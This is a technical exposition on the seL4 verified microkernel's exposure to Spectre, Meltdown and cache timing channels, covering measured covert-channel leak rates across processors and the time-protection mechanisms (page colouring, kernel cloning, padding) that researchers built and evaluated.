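Spectre instead makes a victim's own code leak data. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a program that reads element i of an array only if i is less than the array's length. An attacker first trains the branch predictor with valid values of i, then supplies one that is too large. The processor predicts that the check will pass and reads beyond the end of the array. It later corrects the mistake, but the read has already changed the cache.

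In January 2018 it was unclear which processors were vulnerable to Meltdown. In *x86 kernel address space side channels*, a thread on the seL4 mailing list, Van Gelderen (2018) wrote that nobody had reproduced the attack on AMD or Arm chips. Alex Elsayed replied that those chips also made the forbidden access, and that the discoverers had left the question open. Arm's *Kernel Mitigations Detail v1.5* (2018) lists a defence against Meltdown. It also lists an Arm-specific variant of the attack that reads system registers. Spectre affected processors from all the major vendors.

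The defences added in seL4 version 9 were for x86. On 64-bit x86, the kernel can hide itself while a program runs, except for a small fixed window of code used to enter and leave the kernel. Users can turn this off if their processor isn't vulnerable. A software defence against Spectre protects the kernel by default, but it doesn't stop programs from attacking each other. To block some forms of that attack, users can have the kernel reset some branch prediction state whenever it switches between programs. seL4's list of releases marks these defences as unverified.

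Neither attack contradicted a theorem about seL4, partly because x86 had only a proof of functional correctness and no security theorems. But the result would have been the same on 32-bit Arm, which had the full set of proofs, because both attacks extract data by timing the cache, and the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing.

It isn't clear that the processors violated their specifications. With Meltdown, the forbidden value never reaches a register that the program can read, and the processor raises the fault as it should. Van Gelderen nevertheless called Meltdown a design flaw in Intel's chips. Either way, the assumption that the hardware model includes every channel that matters was clearly wrong.

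Murray and van Oorschot point out that no observation of the real world can refute a sound proof, because the proof is about a model. For the same reason, the proof alone can't show that a real machine is safe. That also requires the claim that the machine behaves like the model, which observations can refute.

### Whether proof only moves the risk

One criticism of verification is that it shifts risk into the assumptions and the unproved programs that run on top of the verified code. Murray, who was first author of the paper on seL4's confidentiality proof, and van Oorschot take this criticism seriously. They compare the assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Most users can't check them, and even experts find it hard to tell what a theorem guarantees. Benjamin Pierce, a leading verification researcher, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well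 enough to give two lectures on it. In February 2018, a Google search returned over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

The kernel could not stop the helicopter's mission manager program from accepting false data sent by the camera, so the program had to check the data itself. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel doesn't guarantee that the system enforces isolation.

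The verifiers reply that a proof greatly reduces what an evaluator has to check. Klein argued in 2009 that the correctness proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so people can concentrate on what remains, and the seL4 Foundation makes the same argument. According to the seL4 FAQ, anyone who relies on testing instead must trust the same hardware and also the assumptions behind the tests.

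The defects partly support this reply. The two from version 16 that affected verified configurations were in cache handling and context switching, which the proofs explicitly assume to be correct, so an evaluator would have known roughly where to look. But no manual review caught the cache defect before 2026, and the marker that Lyons found was even harder to spot because the model left it out entirely.

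The proof checker itself can also have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, refers to two reports from August 2026 on soundness bugs in the core of Lean, another proof assistant. Such a bug can let the checker accept a false theorem. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one with its own consistency proof, so that users can check their work several times. seL4's proofs use Isabelle, a separate system, so the Lean bugs provide little direct evidence about them. De Moura also writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities. The HACMS red team did not have their help.

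Murray and van Oorschot ask how much a proof is worth when one of its assumptions fails. They mention the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, whose components all come from trusted authors. Its designers might want memory isolation but accept leaks through interrupts. However, the confidentiality theorem assumes that nearly all interrupts are off, so if the designers leave them on, the theorem as stated provides no guarantee, even for memory. A weaker theorem that would help them may be implicit in the existing proof, but as of 2018 nobody had proved it.

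## Timing leaks measured on the verified kernel

When Murray and colleagues published the confidentiality proof in 2013, they named three timing channels that remained in seL4: shared caches, devices that partitions may share, and time slices that a partition can overrun. The proof covers none of these, so researchers had to measure how much they leak. Most experiments since then have concerned caches and similar hardware.

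### Overrunning a time slice

If partition 2 makes a system call just before the timer tick, partition 1 starts late, because the kernel doesn't respond to the tick until the call ends or next checks for interrupts. A Trojan in partition 2 can make a long call at the end of its slice to send a 1, or no call to send a 0. A spy with a clock in partition 1 can read the bit from its own starting time, even if the kernel empties the caches between slices.

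Murray and colleagues suggest two remedies. A designer could forbid system calls inside partitions, as traditional separation kernels do, which would greatly reduce the leak but give up most of what seL4 offers. The alternative is a "yellow light", where the kernel refuses system calls near the end of a slice. If no call can delay the tick by more than 50 microseconds, the kernel can refuse all calls in the last 50 microseconds of the slice. Every call it accepts will then finish before the tick, and partition 1 will start on time. With a slice of one millisecond, partition 2 cannot make system calls for 5% of its slice.

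This works only if the delay can never exceed 50 microseconds. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017) developed a method for calculating such limits for seL4 that automatically works out how many times each loop in the kernel can run. Murray and colleagues thought a yellow light could close the channel completely, but they didn't build one because the right balance between speed and leakage depends on the system.

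### How to measure a channel

To measure a channel, researchers write both the Trojan and the spy. The Trojan sends a random sequence of known inputs, and the spy records an output for each one, usually a time. The results go into a channel matrix, which gives the probability of each output for each input. Here is a made-up example in which the spy only distinguishes fast readings from slow ones:

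| Spy's reading | Trojan sends 0 | Trojan sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 75% | 25% |
| Slow | 25% | 75% |

If the two columns were the same, the spy would learn nothing. Mutual information measures how much the spy learns from each input on average, in bits:

I = Σ p(x) · p(y|x) · log₂( p(y|x) / p(y) ), summed over all inputs x and outputs y.

If the Trojan sends 0 and 1 equally often, half of all readings are fast and half are slow. The formula then gives 0.75 · log₂(1.5) + 0.25 · log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits per input. If the Trojan can send 500 inputs per second, the channel carries about 94 bits per second. With suitable encoding, a 512-bit key would leak in less than six seconds.

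The earlier seL4 papers report channel capacity, which is the mutual information when the Trojan sends inputs in the proportions that leak the most. Capacity and mutual information are equal in this example. Ge (2019) switched to mutual information in the thesis *Principled Elimination of Microarchitectural Timing Channels through Operating-System Enforced Time Protection*. The earlier calculation treated every output as a separate value, ignoring that 1,000 cycles is closer to 1,001 than to 5,000, so it could miss patterns. The newer one treats time as continuous and takes nearby readings into account.

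### Telling a leak from noise

Even if the Trojan has no influence, the columns of a measured matrix will differ slightly by chance. Suppose the spy takes only eight readings, four for each input. Three of the four are fast when the Trojan sends 0, and one of the four is fast when it sends 1. The percentages are the same as before, so the formula again gives 0.19 bits.

This result can be checked by pooling the eight readings and dealing them out at random between the two inputs, which destroys any real connection between input and reading. Of the 70 ways to do this, 34 give 0.19 bits or more, so the original result could easily have been luck. With 400 readings for each input and the same percentages, the largest result from a thousand random deals would typically be only about 0.01 bits, so 0.19 bits would be a real leak.

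In *Your Processor Leaks Information*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2016) shuffled their readings 1,000 times and used the largest result as a noise threshold. A measured leak above the threshold has a less than 0.1% probability of coming from chance alone. On an Arm Cortex-A9 that flushed its caches at every switch, they measured 0.70 bits per input through the instruction cache, with a threshold of 0.38, and concluded that at least 0.3 bits were real. At a thousand switches per second, this would leak a typical RSA key in less than half a minute.

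A channel may still leak even if the measured result is below the threshold. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an input that has an unusual effect once in a million readings. With 10,000 readings, only about one experiment in a hundred would reveal it. Smaller leaks also take longer to detect, because halving the threshold requires about twice as many readings. To detect a leak of 10 bits per second on one of their Arm chips, Cock and colleagues would have needed 32,000 readings for each of 32,768 inputs, which would take 36 days at three milliseconds per reading.

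An experiment also tests only one Trojan and one spy, a limitation that more readings wouldn't remove. A better pair might leak more information through the same hardware.

### Cache leaks on six processors

Cock and colleagues collected about 2,000 hours of observations of seL4 on five Arm chips and one Intel chip. A Trojan and a spy took turns on one core. The Trojan wrote to a chosen number of cache lines, and the spy then counted how many lines of its own memory it could access in one time slice. The more of the spy's data the Trojan had pushed out of the cache, the fewer lines the spy reached. The spy didn't need a hardware clock, because the regular timer tick marked the end of each slice.

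Instruction-based scheduling, one of two defences tested, ends a time slice after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. A spy that has many cache misses then gets a longer slice and reaches the same number of cache lines as usual. The defence helps only if the spy has no other clock, which rules out most systems with a network connection.

The other defence, page colouring, stops the Trojan and the spy from competing for the second-level cache. On the Exynos4412 chip, four bits of the physical address help select the cache set and also belong to the page number. These bits give 16 "colours" of page, and pages of different colours never use the same cache set. Each partition gets its own colours. Colouring doesn't work for the first-level caches, so the kernel flushes those whenever it switches partitions.

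The table gives the leak in bits per second, with the noise threshold in brackets:

| Chip | Core and year | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Page colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 | ARM1136, 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 (0.02) | 7.1 (3.8) |
| DM3730 | Cortex-A8, 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 (0.26) | 1.7 (0.9) |
| AM3358 | Cortex-A8, 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 (0.32) | 5.0 (2.7) |
| iMX.6 | Cortex-A9, 2011 | 2,100 | – | 12 (6.3) |
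| Exynos4412 | Cortex-A9, 2012 | 2,400 | 400 (1.2) | 27 (15) |
| E6550 | Intel Conroe, 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 (11) | 76 (42) |

Both defences greatly reduced the leak, but only one result fell below its threshold, and that threshold was fairly high. For comparison, the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's security criteria from the 1980s, recommends auditing any channel above 0.1 bits per second.

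Instruction-based scheduling almost closed the channel on the oldest chip but worked poorly on the newest. On the simpler Arm cores, the spy reached exactly 10,000 lines in every slice, whatever the Trojan did. On the Exynos4412, the interrupt that ends the slice arrived late, and the delay varied. The core seemed to delay the interrupt until execution paused, for example on a cache miss. The Trojan influences how often the spy has cache misses, so it also influences the delay.

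Page colouring has a similar problem, because it doesn't divide the TLB. Flushing the TLB as well reduced the Exynos4412's leak only from 27 to 25 bits per second, still above the threshold. At 25 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key would leak in about 41 seconds. Cock and colleagues couldn't find the source of the remaining leak.

On the AM3358, the measured leak depended heavily on what the spy recorded. With page colouring, the usual spy received 5 bits per second, but one that also recorded the processor's cycle counter received 2,900. The spy's measuring loop either stopped at once or ran for an extra time slice, depending on exactly when the timer tick fell, so a shift of a few cycles became a difference of hundreds of thousands of cycles.

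The counter itself was also a channel. It seemed to miss a cycle whenever the processor mispredicted a branch, which leaked 1,100 bits per second. The kernel could close this channel by giving each partition a virtual counter.

### A leak over the network

Cock and colleagues also measured a side channel that an attacker can exploit from another machine. The attack, called Lucky 13, targets encrypted connections that use the OpenSSL library. The attacker intercepts an encrypted packet, alters it and sends it to the server. The server decrypts and checks the packet before rejecting it, and how long this takes depends on the packet's contents. In the experiment, the attacker had to use a single response time to distinguish between two packets, so random guessing would be right half the time.

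An attacker on an adjacent machine was right almost every time against the vulnerable version of OpenSSL. An attacker in Oregon was right 63% of the time against a server in Sydney, 12,000 kilometres away. The OpenSSL developers had tried to fix the problem by making the check take the same time for every packet, but the adjacent attacker was still right 62% of the time.

Fixed-time delivery makes the kernel hold each reply until a set interval has passed. This reduced the attack's success rate to 57% without changes to OpenSSL, and added about 10 microseconds to each response, compared with 60 for the OpenSSL fix. However, the prototype couldn't accept new packets while it was waiting, so it started dropping them at 1,400 per second, whereas the unprotected server handled 3,000. Letting a second thread work during the wait restored most of the throughput but was insecure, because the attacker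 could then observe variation in the throughput instead.

### State that no instruction could clear

Page colouring can't divide the hardware inside a core, such as the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictor. The kernel has to reset these parts when it switches between partitions, which it can do only if the processor has suitable instructions. Ge and colleagues investigated whether processors have them.

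The researchers ran their Trojan and spy directly on seL4, with no other software. Because of the confidentiality proof, they could assume that any leak they found was a timing channel. They tested the data cache, the instruction cache, the TLB and two parts of the branch predictor: the branch target buffer, which records where recent branches led, and the branch history buffer, which records whether the program took them.

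On Intel's processors, the kernel could flush every level of cache with one instruction. It could also flush the TLB and turn off the data prefetcher, which loads data that a program may soon need. Intel's processors had no instruction for resetting the branch predictor, but Arm's did. Arm's processors could also flush the first-level caches separately. The kernel could not reset or turn off the instruction prefetcher on either company's processors.

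The table shows the channels that survived best, in bits per input, before and after the researchers applied every reset available:

| Processor | Instruction cache | Branch target buffer | Branch history buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge | 3.7 → 0.85 | 2.0 → 1.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Intel Haswell (64-bit) | 0.46 → 0.36 | 4.1 → 1.6 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Intel Skylake | 0.37 → 0.18 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
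| Arm Cortex-A9 | 4.0 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 0.07 | 1.0 → 0.009 |
| Arm Cortex-A53 | 4.5 → 0.5 | 1.3 → 0.15 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Arm Cortex-A57 | 6 → 2.8 | – | – |

All the remaining leaks were above their noise thresholds, though some only just. The resets failed most clearly on Intel's branch history buffer, where the Trojan sent one bit at a time and the spy still received all of it. On Skylake, the typical gap between the spy's readings for 0 and 1 even grew from 10 cycles to 20, according to *Your Processor Leaks Information*.

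The effect of each reset also depends on the others. Flushing Skylake's TLB reduced the TLB channel only from 2.5 bits to 2.2, presumably because the data cache still held copies of the translations. Applying all the resets together reduced it to 0.11 bits.

The leak through the instruction cache was harder to explain. Ge and colleagues suspected that Intel's flush instruction might be skipping this cache, so they rewrote the spy's code before each flush to force the hardware to discard the old copy, but the leak remained. They suspected the instruction prefetcher but couldn't confirm it without documentation from the manufacturers.

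The Cortex-A9 matters most for seL4 because it is the processor on the Sabre Lite board, which has the fullest set of proofs. The 2016 figure for its instruction cache is probably too high. The researchers measured a leak of 1.0 bits after all resets, against a noise threshold of 0.72. Ge measured the channel again for the 2019 thesis, with about four times as many readings and the newer calculation, and the leak fell from 2.5 bits to 0.0007. This channel was effectively closed, although Ge still concluded that every processor examined had some state that no documented instruction could clear.

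### Intel's changes after Spectre

Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, retested the three Intel designs and the Cortex-A53. The branch history buffer still leaked on all four. The branch target buffer leaked on Haswell and Skylake but no longer showed a visible leak on Sandy Bridge, where the 2016 result had been close to its threshold.

By then Intel had responded to Spectre by updating its microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. The update added controls that limit how one program can influence branch prediction in another. The first version closed most of the remaining channels but left one on Haswell and one on Skylake. Intel withdrew that version because it caused problems when machines started up. Ge, Yarom and Heiser found that its replacement closed all the remaining channels they had observed on Haswell and Skylake.

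Intel had no instruction for flushing only the first-level cache, so flushing it meant flushing every level. On Sandy Bridge, a full flush took up to 12 milliseconds, including the time to reload the data, while the time slices in the 2016 tests were one millisecond long. The researchers considered a full flush far too slow to do at every switch between partitions. They estimated that flushing just the first-level data cache would take about a microsecond.

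The Skylake channel may not have been closed. A graph in slides by Heiser (2019) still shows a small leak through Skylake's branch history buffer with Intel's new controls. The slides cite the 2018 paper, so the graph may come from the first version of the microcode. Slides from a January 2020 meeting of IFIP WG10.4 (2020), a working group on dependable computing, again show leaks through the branch history buffers of an Intel processor and a Cortex-A53.

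These findings apply to particular chips, the newest released in 2015, and don't show how much current Intel or Arm processors leak. The Trustworthy Systems project page still says that complete time protection isn't possible on "present hardware", but it bases this on the group's earlier investigations and gives no measurements of newer Intel or Arm chips. The group's more recent hardware work has mostly been on RISC-V, where researchers can change the processor itself.

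## Time protection: the mechanisms and their measured effect

Page colouring and cache flushes each cover only part of the hardware that partitions share, and experiments repeatedly showed leaks through the rest. In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge and colleagues combined these defences with several new ones. They define time protection as a collection of operating-system mechanisms that together prevent one partition's activity from affecting how fast another runs. They built these mechanisms into a research version of seL4, which the proofs don't cover, and tested it on an Intel Haswell processor and an Arm Cortex-A9.

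The kernel either divides a piece of hardware between the partitions or resets it at every switch. A reset works only if the partitions take turns using the hardware. If they run at the same time on different cores, the kernel has to divide any hardware the cores share.

### Confinement and cloud

The design addresses two threat scenarios. In the confinement scenario, which goes back to Lampson, a Trojan deliberately signals to a spy, as in the example with the two partitions and the encryption key. Only one partition may run at a time, so the system either uses a single core or switches all cores to the next partition together.

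In the cloud scenario, different customers' virtual machines run at the same time on different cores of one processor. They can all communicate with the outside world, so a Trojan in one could send its secrets over the network, and closing covert channels would achieve little. The aim is to stop side channels between customers. Cloud providers make money by keeping their hardware busy, so they wouldn't accept a defence that slows everything down or requires a separate processor for each customer.

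### Five requirements and the leaks behind them

Ge and colleagues set out five requirements for the operating system:

| Requirement | Leak if the system doesn't meet it |
|---|---|
| Flush the state inside a core at every partition switch | The spy times its own execution to find out which cache lines, TLB entries or branch predictions the Trojan changed |
| Give each partition its own copy of the kernel | The Trojan's system calls load kernel code into parts of the cache that the spy uses |
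| Make access to any remaining shared kernel data deterministic | The kernel reaches this data faster if the previous partition's activity left it in the cache |
| Pad the flush to its worst-case duration | The flush takes longer if the Trojan has modified more cache lines |
| Turn off or partition all interrupts except the kernel's timer | The Trojan programs a device to interrupt the spy at a chosen moment |

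Padding is necessary partly because of the flush itself. Emptying the caches closes one channel, but the time this takes opens another.

Not every system needs all five. Nobody has shown that interrupts can serve as a side channel, so a cloud provider can ignore them. It may also not need padding, which the researchers say adds the most overhead of any operation.

### Dividing a cache by colour

Flushing a large cache is slow, and it doesn't help if several cores use the cache at once. The kernel's alternative is page colouring. A cache of size S, with w lines in each set and memory pages of size P, has

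S / (w × P) colours.

The Cortex-A9's second-level cache holds 1 MiB and has 16 lines per set. With 4 KiB pages, this gives 1,024 / (16 × 4) = 16 colours.

The formula follows from how memory maps to the cache. This cache has 32-byte lines, so it has 2,048 sets, and the 128 lines of one page map to 128 neighbouring sets. The sets therefore form 16 groups, called colours, and a page's physical address determines its colour. If one partition gets pages of eight colours and another gets pages of the other eight, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

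Haswell's second-level cache has 256 KiB and eight lines per set, so it has only eight colours. Its first-level caches have 32 KiB each and also eight lines per set, which gives a single colour, so the kernel can't divide them by colour. The set used in a first-level cache also generally depends on the address that the program uses, which the kernel doesn't control. The kernel therefore has to flush these caches.

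Intel's third-level cache is more complicated because it consists of several slices, and the processor picks a slice for each address with an undocumented function. Ge made no assumptions about this function and used only the colours within a slice (32 on Haswell). Colouring memory for the second-level cache also divides the third-level cache.

The root task sorts the free memory into coloured pools and builds each partition from one pool. The kernel does not keep track of colours. Because each partition supplies the memory for the kernel's records about it, those records automatically have the right colours. Getting the same result in Linux would take much more work, because Linux allocates such records from its own pool.

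Colouring has several drawbacks:

- Partitions can't share any physical pages, even read-only ones such as library code, so the system may need more memory. This is unavoidable, because earlier attacks extracted secrets through shared code.
- Programs can't use very large pages, such as the 2 MiB pages on x86, because a page of that size usually covers every colour.
- To move a colour from one partition to another, the system must first copy all the affected pages elsewhere.
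- There can't be more partitions than colours. On Haswell the limit is eight, or 32 if the system colours only the third-level cache.

### Why the kernel's own code leaks

Even when all the memory of user programs is coloured, the programs still share the kernel's code, which normally exists only once and occupies pages of many colours. When the Trojan makes a system call, the processor loads the code for that call into the cache, and some of it evicts the spy's data from the spy's share.

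Ge and colleagues tested this on Haswell with a Trojan and a spy that had separate colours and took turns on one core in one-millisecond slices. The spy first found which parts of its own share of the cache the kernel uses, by making a system call and checking where its cache misses increased. In each slice, the Trojan sent one of four symbols by making one of three system calls or none. The spy then timed how long it took to read its data back. This took 500 to 700 cycles if the Trojan had made either of two of the calls, and 200 to 600 if it had made the third call or none.

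The channel carried 0.79 bits per input. At one input every two milliseconds, that is 395 bits per second, which would leak a 512-bit key in 1.3 seconds. Ge reports that flushing and padding were already on in this experiment, so neither closes the channel.

The leak was much smaller on the Cortex-A9, at 0.02 bits per input. The A9's prefetcher reloaded much of the spy's data before the spy could detect that it was missing. The Trojan had to make all three system calls in a row to produce a usable signal.

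### Cloning the kernel

Ge and colleagues added a system call that clones the kernel while the system is running, rather than building several copies into the boot image. Building them in would make the number of partitions part of the kernel, so a change of policy would mean changing the kernel and weakening or redoing its verification.

To create a clone, the root task turns some of a partition's coloured memory into a new type of object, a kernel image, and sets aside enough memory of the same colours to hold the copy. It gives the image an identifier that lets the hardware tell its address space from others, then makes the clone call. The kernel copies its code, read-only data and stack into the new memory and creates an idle thread. Each thread object records which kernel handles that thread's system calls, so when the Trojan makes a system call, it runs kernel code in memory of the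 Trojan's own colours.

Cloning requires a capability with the right to clone. The root task can withhold this right from the partitions, or pass it on so that a partition with more than one colour can divide itself further.

With cloned kernels, the leak on Haswell fell from 0.79 bits to 0.6 millibits (thousandths of a bit), which is below the 1 millibit that the measuring tool can resolve. On the Cortex-A9, it fell from 20 millibits to zero.

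The clones still share about 9.5 KiB of data per core on x86, which they need to hand the processor over to each other. Most of it is the scheduler's queues, tables of interrupt handlers and a table that controls access to devices. The team checked by hand that this data contains no partition's private information and that its location doesn't depend on such information. Ge acknowledges that a verified version would need a proof of this. The kernel also loads all the shared data into the cache at every partition switch, so that the next access takes the same time whatever happened before. Later work showed that this preloading is not enough.

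### Partitioning interrupts

The confidentiality theorem applies only if all interrupts except the timer's are disabled, which forces drivers to poll their devices. Time protection is less restrictive. The root task assigns each interrupt source to a kernel image, and while a partition runs, only its own interrupts and the kernel's timer are enabled. A device interrupt that arrives during another partition's slice has to wait.

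Haswell needs an extra step because an interrupt may already be on its way to the core when the kernel turns off its source. After turning the interrupts off, the kernel checks for any still pending and acknowledges them, so that they can't arrive during the next partition's time slice.

To measure the leak, Ge and colleagues gave the Trojan control of a timer device and used slices of 10 milliseconds. The Trojan set the timer to go off 13 to 17 milliseconds later and then slept, so the interrupt arrived 3 to 7 milliseconds into the spy's slice. The interrupt briefly stopped the spy's execution, which let the spy tell when it had arrived. The measured leak on Haswell was 0.9 bits per slice. Assigning the interrupt to the Trojan's partition reduced the measured leak to 0.5 millibits, which is within the noise.

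### The steps of a partition switch

When the timer tick ends a slice, the kernel goes through twelve steps. It performs the steps in bold only when the next thread belongs to a different kernel image:

1. Acquire the kernel lock.
2. Process the timer tick as usual.
3. **Turn off the old partition's interrupts.**
4. **Switch to the new kernel's stack.**
5. Switch to the new thread, which also switches to the new kernel.
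6. Release the kernel lock.
7. **Turn on the new partition's interrupts.**
8. **Flush the state inside the core.**
9. **Load the shared kernel data into the cache.**
10. **Wait until the padding time is over.**
11. Set the timer for the next tick.
12. Return to user mode.

Switching kernels takes little extra work because every clone uses the same virtual addresses. The kernel copies its stack to the new kernel's stack, then changes the page tables as it would for any new thread. The same addresses then map to the new kernel's code.

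The kernel has to load the shared data before the wait, so that the wait hides how long the loading took. That time depends on which caches already hold the data.

To flush, the kernel used Arm's instructions on the Cortex-A9, and Intel's TLB flush and new branch prediction controls on Haswell. Intel had no instruction for flushing only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to push their old contents out. It read 512 lines of a 32 KiB buffer to clear the data cache, and executed a chain of 4,096 jumps through another buffer to clear the instruction cache. Ge and colleagues call this method brittle because it relies on guesses about which lines the processor replaces first. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes a better solution, a new processor instruction that clears this state.

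### Padding and the time a flush takes

When the kernel flushes the data cache, the processor must first write all modified lines back to memory, so the Trojan can send a signal by changing how many lines need writing. The spy needs only the processor's cycle counter, which it reads in a loop. A large jump between two readings means that another partition was running. The spy can thus measure both how long its own slice was and how long it was away.

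Under the padding rule stated by Heiser and colleagues, the next partition never starts earlier than the end of the previous slice plus a fixed padding time. This time must cover the slowest possible flush and the longest delay that a system call or an interrupt can cause just before the tick. Padding therefore also handles time slices that overrun, and the kernel doesn't have to refuse system calls near the end of a slice.

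The system's designer sets a padding time for each partition, which applies when the system switches away from that partition. In the two-partition example, the switch from partition 2 to partition 1 needs padding because its length could reveal information about the key. The switch from partition 1 to partition 2 could go unpadded because the policy allows information to flow in that direction.

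Ge and colleagues measured this channel with and without padding, in millibits per input. The noise bound, in brackets, is the highest result that is still consistent with no leak at the 95% level:

| What the spy measured | Haswell, no padding | Haswell, padded | Cortex-A9, no padding | Cortex-A9, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of its own slice | 8.4 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1,400 | 16.3 (24.6) |
| Time away | 8.3 | 0.6 (0.6) | 1,400 | 210 (237.2) |

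No padded result exceeds what noise alone could produce by more than the tool's resolution. But the noise bound for the time away on the Cortex-A9 is so high that the test could have missed a leak of a fifth of a bit. The researchers also didn't calculate the longest time a switch could take. They padded to 58.8 microseconds on Haswell and 62.5 on the Cortex-A9, which according to Ge was about twice the switch time they had measured. A Trojan that made a switch take longer than the padded time could reopen the channel.

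### Caches, address translations and branch prediction

The team then tested each shared part of the core with a Trojan and a spy that took turns. The results are again in millibits per input, with noise bounds in brackets. The figures for the Cortex-A9's second-level cache are from Ge, and the rest are from Ge and colleagues:

| Hardware | Haswell, unprotected | Haswell, protected | Cortex-A9, unprotected | Cortex-A9, protected |
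|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | **50.5 (3.7)** | 1,929 | 0.7 (0.7) |

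Only Haswell's second-level cache clearly still leaked. If two partitions alternated in 10-millisecond slices, the Trojan could send 50 inputs per second. At 50.5 millibits per input, it would leak about 2.5 bits per second, or a 512-bit key in under four minutes. Ge repeated the measurement eight times and got results between 49 and 351 millibits, so the published figure of 50.5 is near the bottom of the range.

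The likely cause is the data prefetcher, which stores patterns in recent memory accesses and which the kernel couldn't reset. Turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, with a noise bound of 4.1. Ge and colleagues thought the rest probably came from the instruction prefetcher, which software can't turn off. In the thesis, Ge found no consistent pattern in the remaining leak and attributed it to noise. Flushing every level of cache closed the channel, but the team considered this too slow.

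The Cortex-A9's data cache is more worrying because the statistical test missed a leak there. The published paper treats this channel as closed. When Ge repeated the experiment for the thesis, the total leakage was again below the noise bound, at 29.7 millibits against 38.8. But a reading of 22,087 cycles appeared about 1% of the time when the Trojan had used more than 60 cache sets, and almost never otherwise. This pattern appeared in all five repeats and disappeared when Ge turned off the prefetcher and the branch predictor. The kernel was already resetting the branch predictor at every switch, so Ge attributed the pattern to the prefetcher.

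Some other channels on the Cortex-A9 have noise bounds above 50 millibits, so a leak as large as the one on Haswell could go unnoticed there too.

### A spy on another core

For the cloud scenario, Ge and colleagues repeated a known attack on GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. The victim program kept decrypting a file on one Haswell core while a spy program on another core monitored the third-level cache, which both cores share.

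The decryption method squares a number for each bit of the secret key in turn, and does an extra multiplication if the bit is 1. Each squaring left a trace in one cache set. The spy could read off the key from the gaps between traces, which were long after a 1 and short after a 0. When the spy and the victim had memory of different colours, the spy could no longer detect any of the victim's activity.

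### What protection costs

The main costs that Ge and colleagues measured were these:

| Measurement | Haswell | Cortex-A9 |
|---|---|---|
| Partition switch without protection | 0.18–0.5 µs | 0.7–1.6 µs |
| Partition switch with protection, before padding | 30 µs | 27–31 µs |
| Partition switch that flushes every cache | 271 µs | 414 µs |
| Message between two processes, original kernel | 381 cycles | 344 cycles |
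| Same message, kernel that supports cloning | 386 cycles | 391 cycles |
| Cloning a kernel | 79 µs | 608 µs |
| Starting a process on Linux, for comparison | 257 µs | 4,300 µs |
| Average slowdown of test programs | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Largest slowdown | 11.1% | 7.1% |

A protected switch takes far longer than an unprotected one, but it happens only once per time slice. With 10-millisecond slices, a 30-microsecond switch takes 0.3% of the time, and padding it to about 60 microseconds raises this to 0.6%. On Haswell, the chain of jumps takes nearly all of the 30 microseconds because the processor mispredicts every jump. The team estimated that proper flush instructions would take well under a microsecond.

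Programs also have to refill the caches after a flush. This adds little time for the first-level caches, since another partition would have replaced their contents during its slice anyway, but it adds much more when every cache is flushed. Ge reports that the total overhead of flushing every cache is up to 5.2% of a 10-millisecond slice on Haswell and 11.5% on the Cortex-A9.

Supporting kernel cloning made messages 14% slower on the Cortex-A9, even when the system used only one kernel. The original kernel marks its own address translations as valid for all programs, so they take up little space in the TLB. A kernel that supports cloning can't do this, because the same address maps to different memory in each clone. The Cortex-A9's TLB handles the extra entries poorly, and the researchers expected a smaller slowdown on newer Arm processors.

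Ge and colleagues report that each clone also takes up 224 KiB of memory on Haswell and 120 KiB on the Cortex-A9, which is very little on a modern machine.

The slowdown figures come from Splash-2, a suite of test programs from 1995. Each program had half the cache colours and shared the processor with an idle partition. Losing half the cache caused most of the slowdown, and programs that work on a lot of data at once slowed down the most. When the programs had three quarters of the colours, Ge measured average slowdowns of 2.4% on Haswell and 0.6% on the Cortex-A9.

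These programs compute continuously, which suits a system with fixed time slices. Ge points out that an interactive program may do only a little work each time it runs, and the system would then pad each short burst to a full slice. The overhead for such a program could be far higher than a few per cent.

### What the design leaves out

The biggest gap in time protection is the memory bus, which connects the cores to main memory. If a Trojan on one core uses a lot of bandwidth, a spy on another core can detect the slowdown in its own memory accesses. The bus stores nothing that the kernel could flush, and mainstream processors offered no way to divide its bandwidth exactly. Intel had a feature that limited each core's bandwidth, but it was too imprecise to stop a covert channel. In their 2018 preprint, Ge and colleagues called a solution likely impossible on the hardware of the time.

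Time protection therefore can't stop a Trojan from leaking information to a spy that runs at the same time on a different core. Ge and colleagues admit that this is very restrictive for a program like a web browser, which would have to stop using its other cores whenever it ran an untrusted script. The bus matters less in the cloud scenario, because nobody had demonstrated a practical side channel through it, and the team thought one was probably infeasible if the bus reveals only the amount of traffic.

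Hyperthreads, which are programs running at the same time on one core, are also out of scope. They share the first-level caches and most other parts of the core, and dividing all of these would amount to building two cores. The design assumes that hyperthreading is off or that all hyperthreads on a core belong to the same partition.

The kernel also doesn't reset everything inside a core. In 2019, other researchers published attacks that read data from small buffers a core uses to load and store data. Ge left measuring the overhead of resetting these buffers for future work. The design stops Spectre attacks between partitions, but stopping attacks such as Meltdown requires changes to the hardware.

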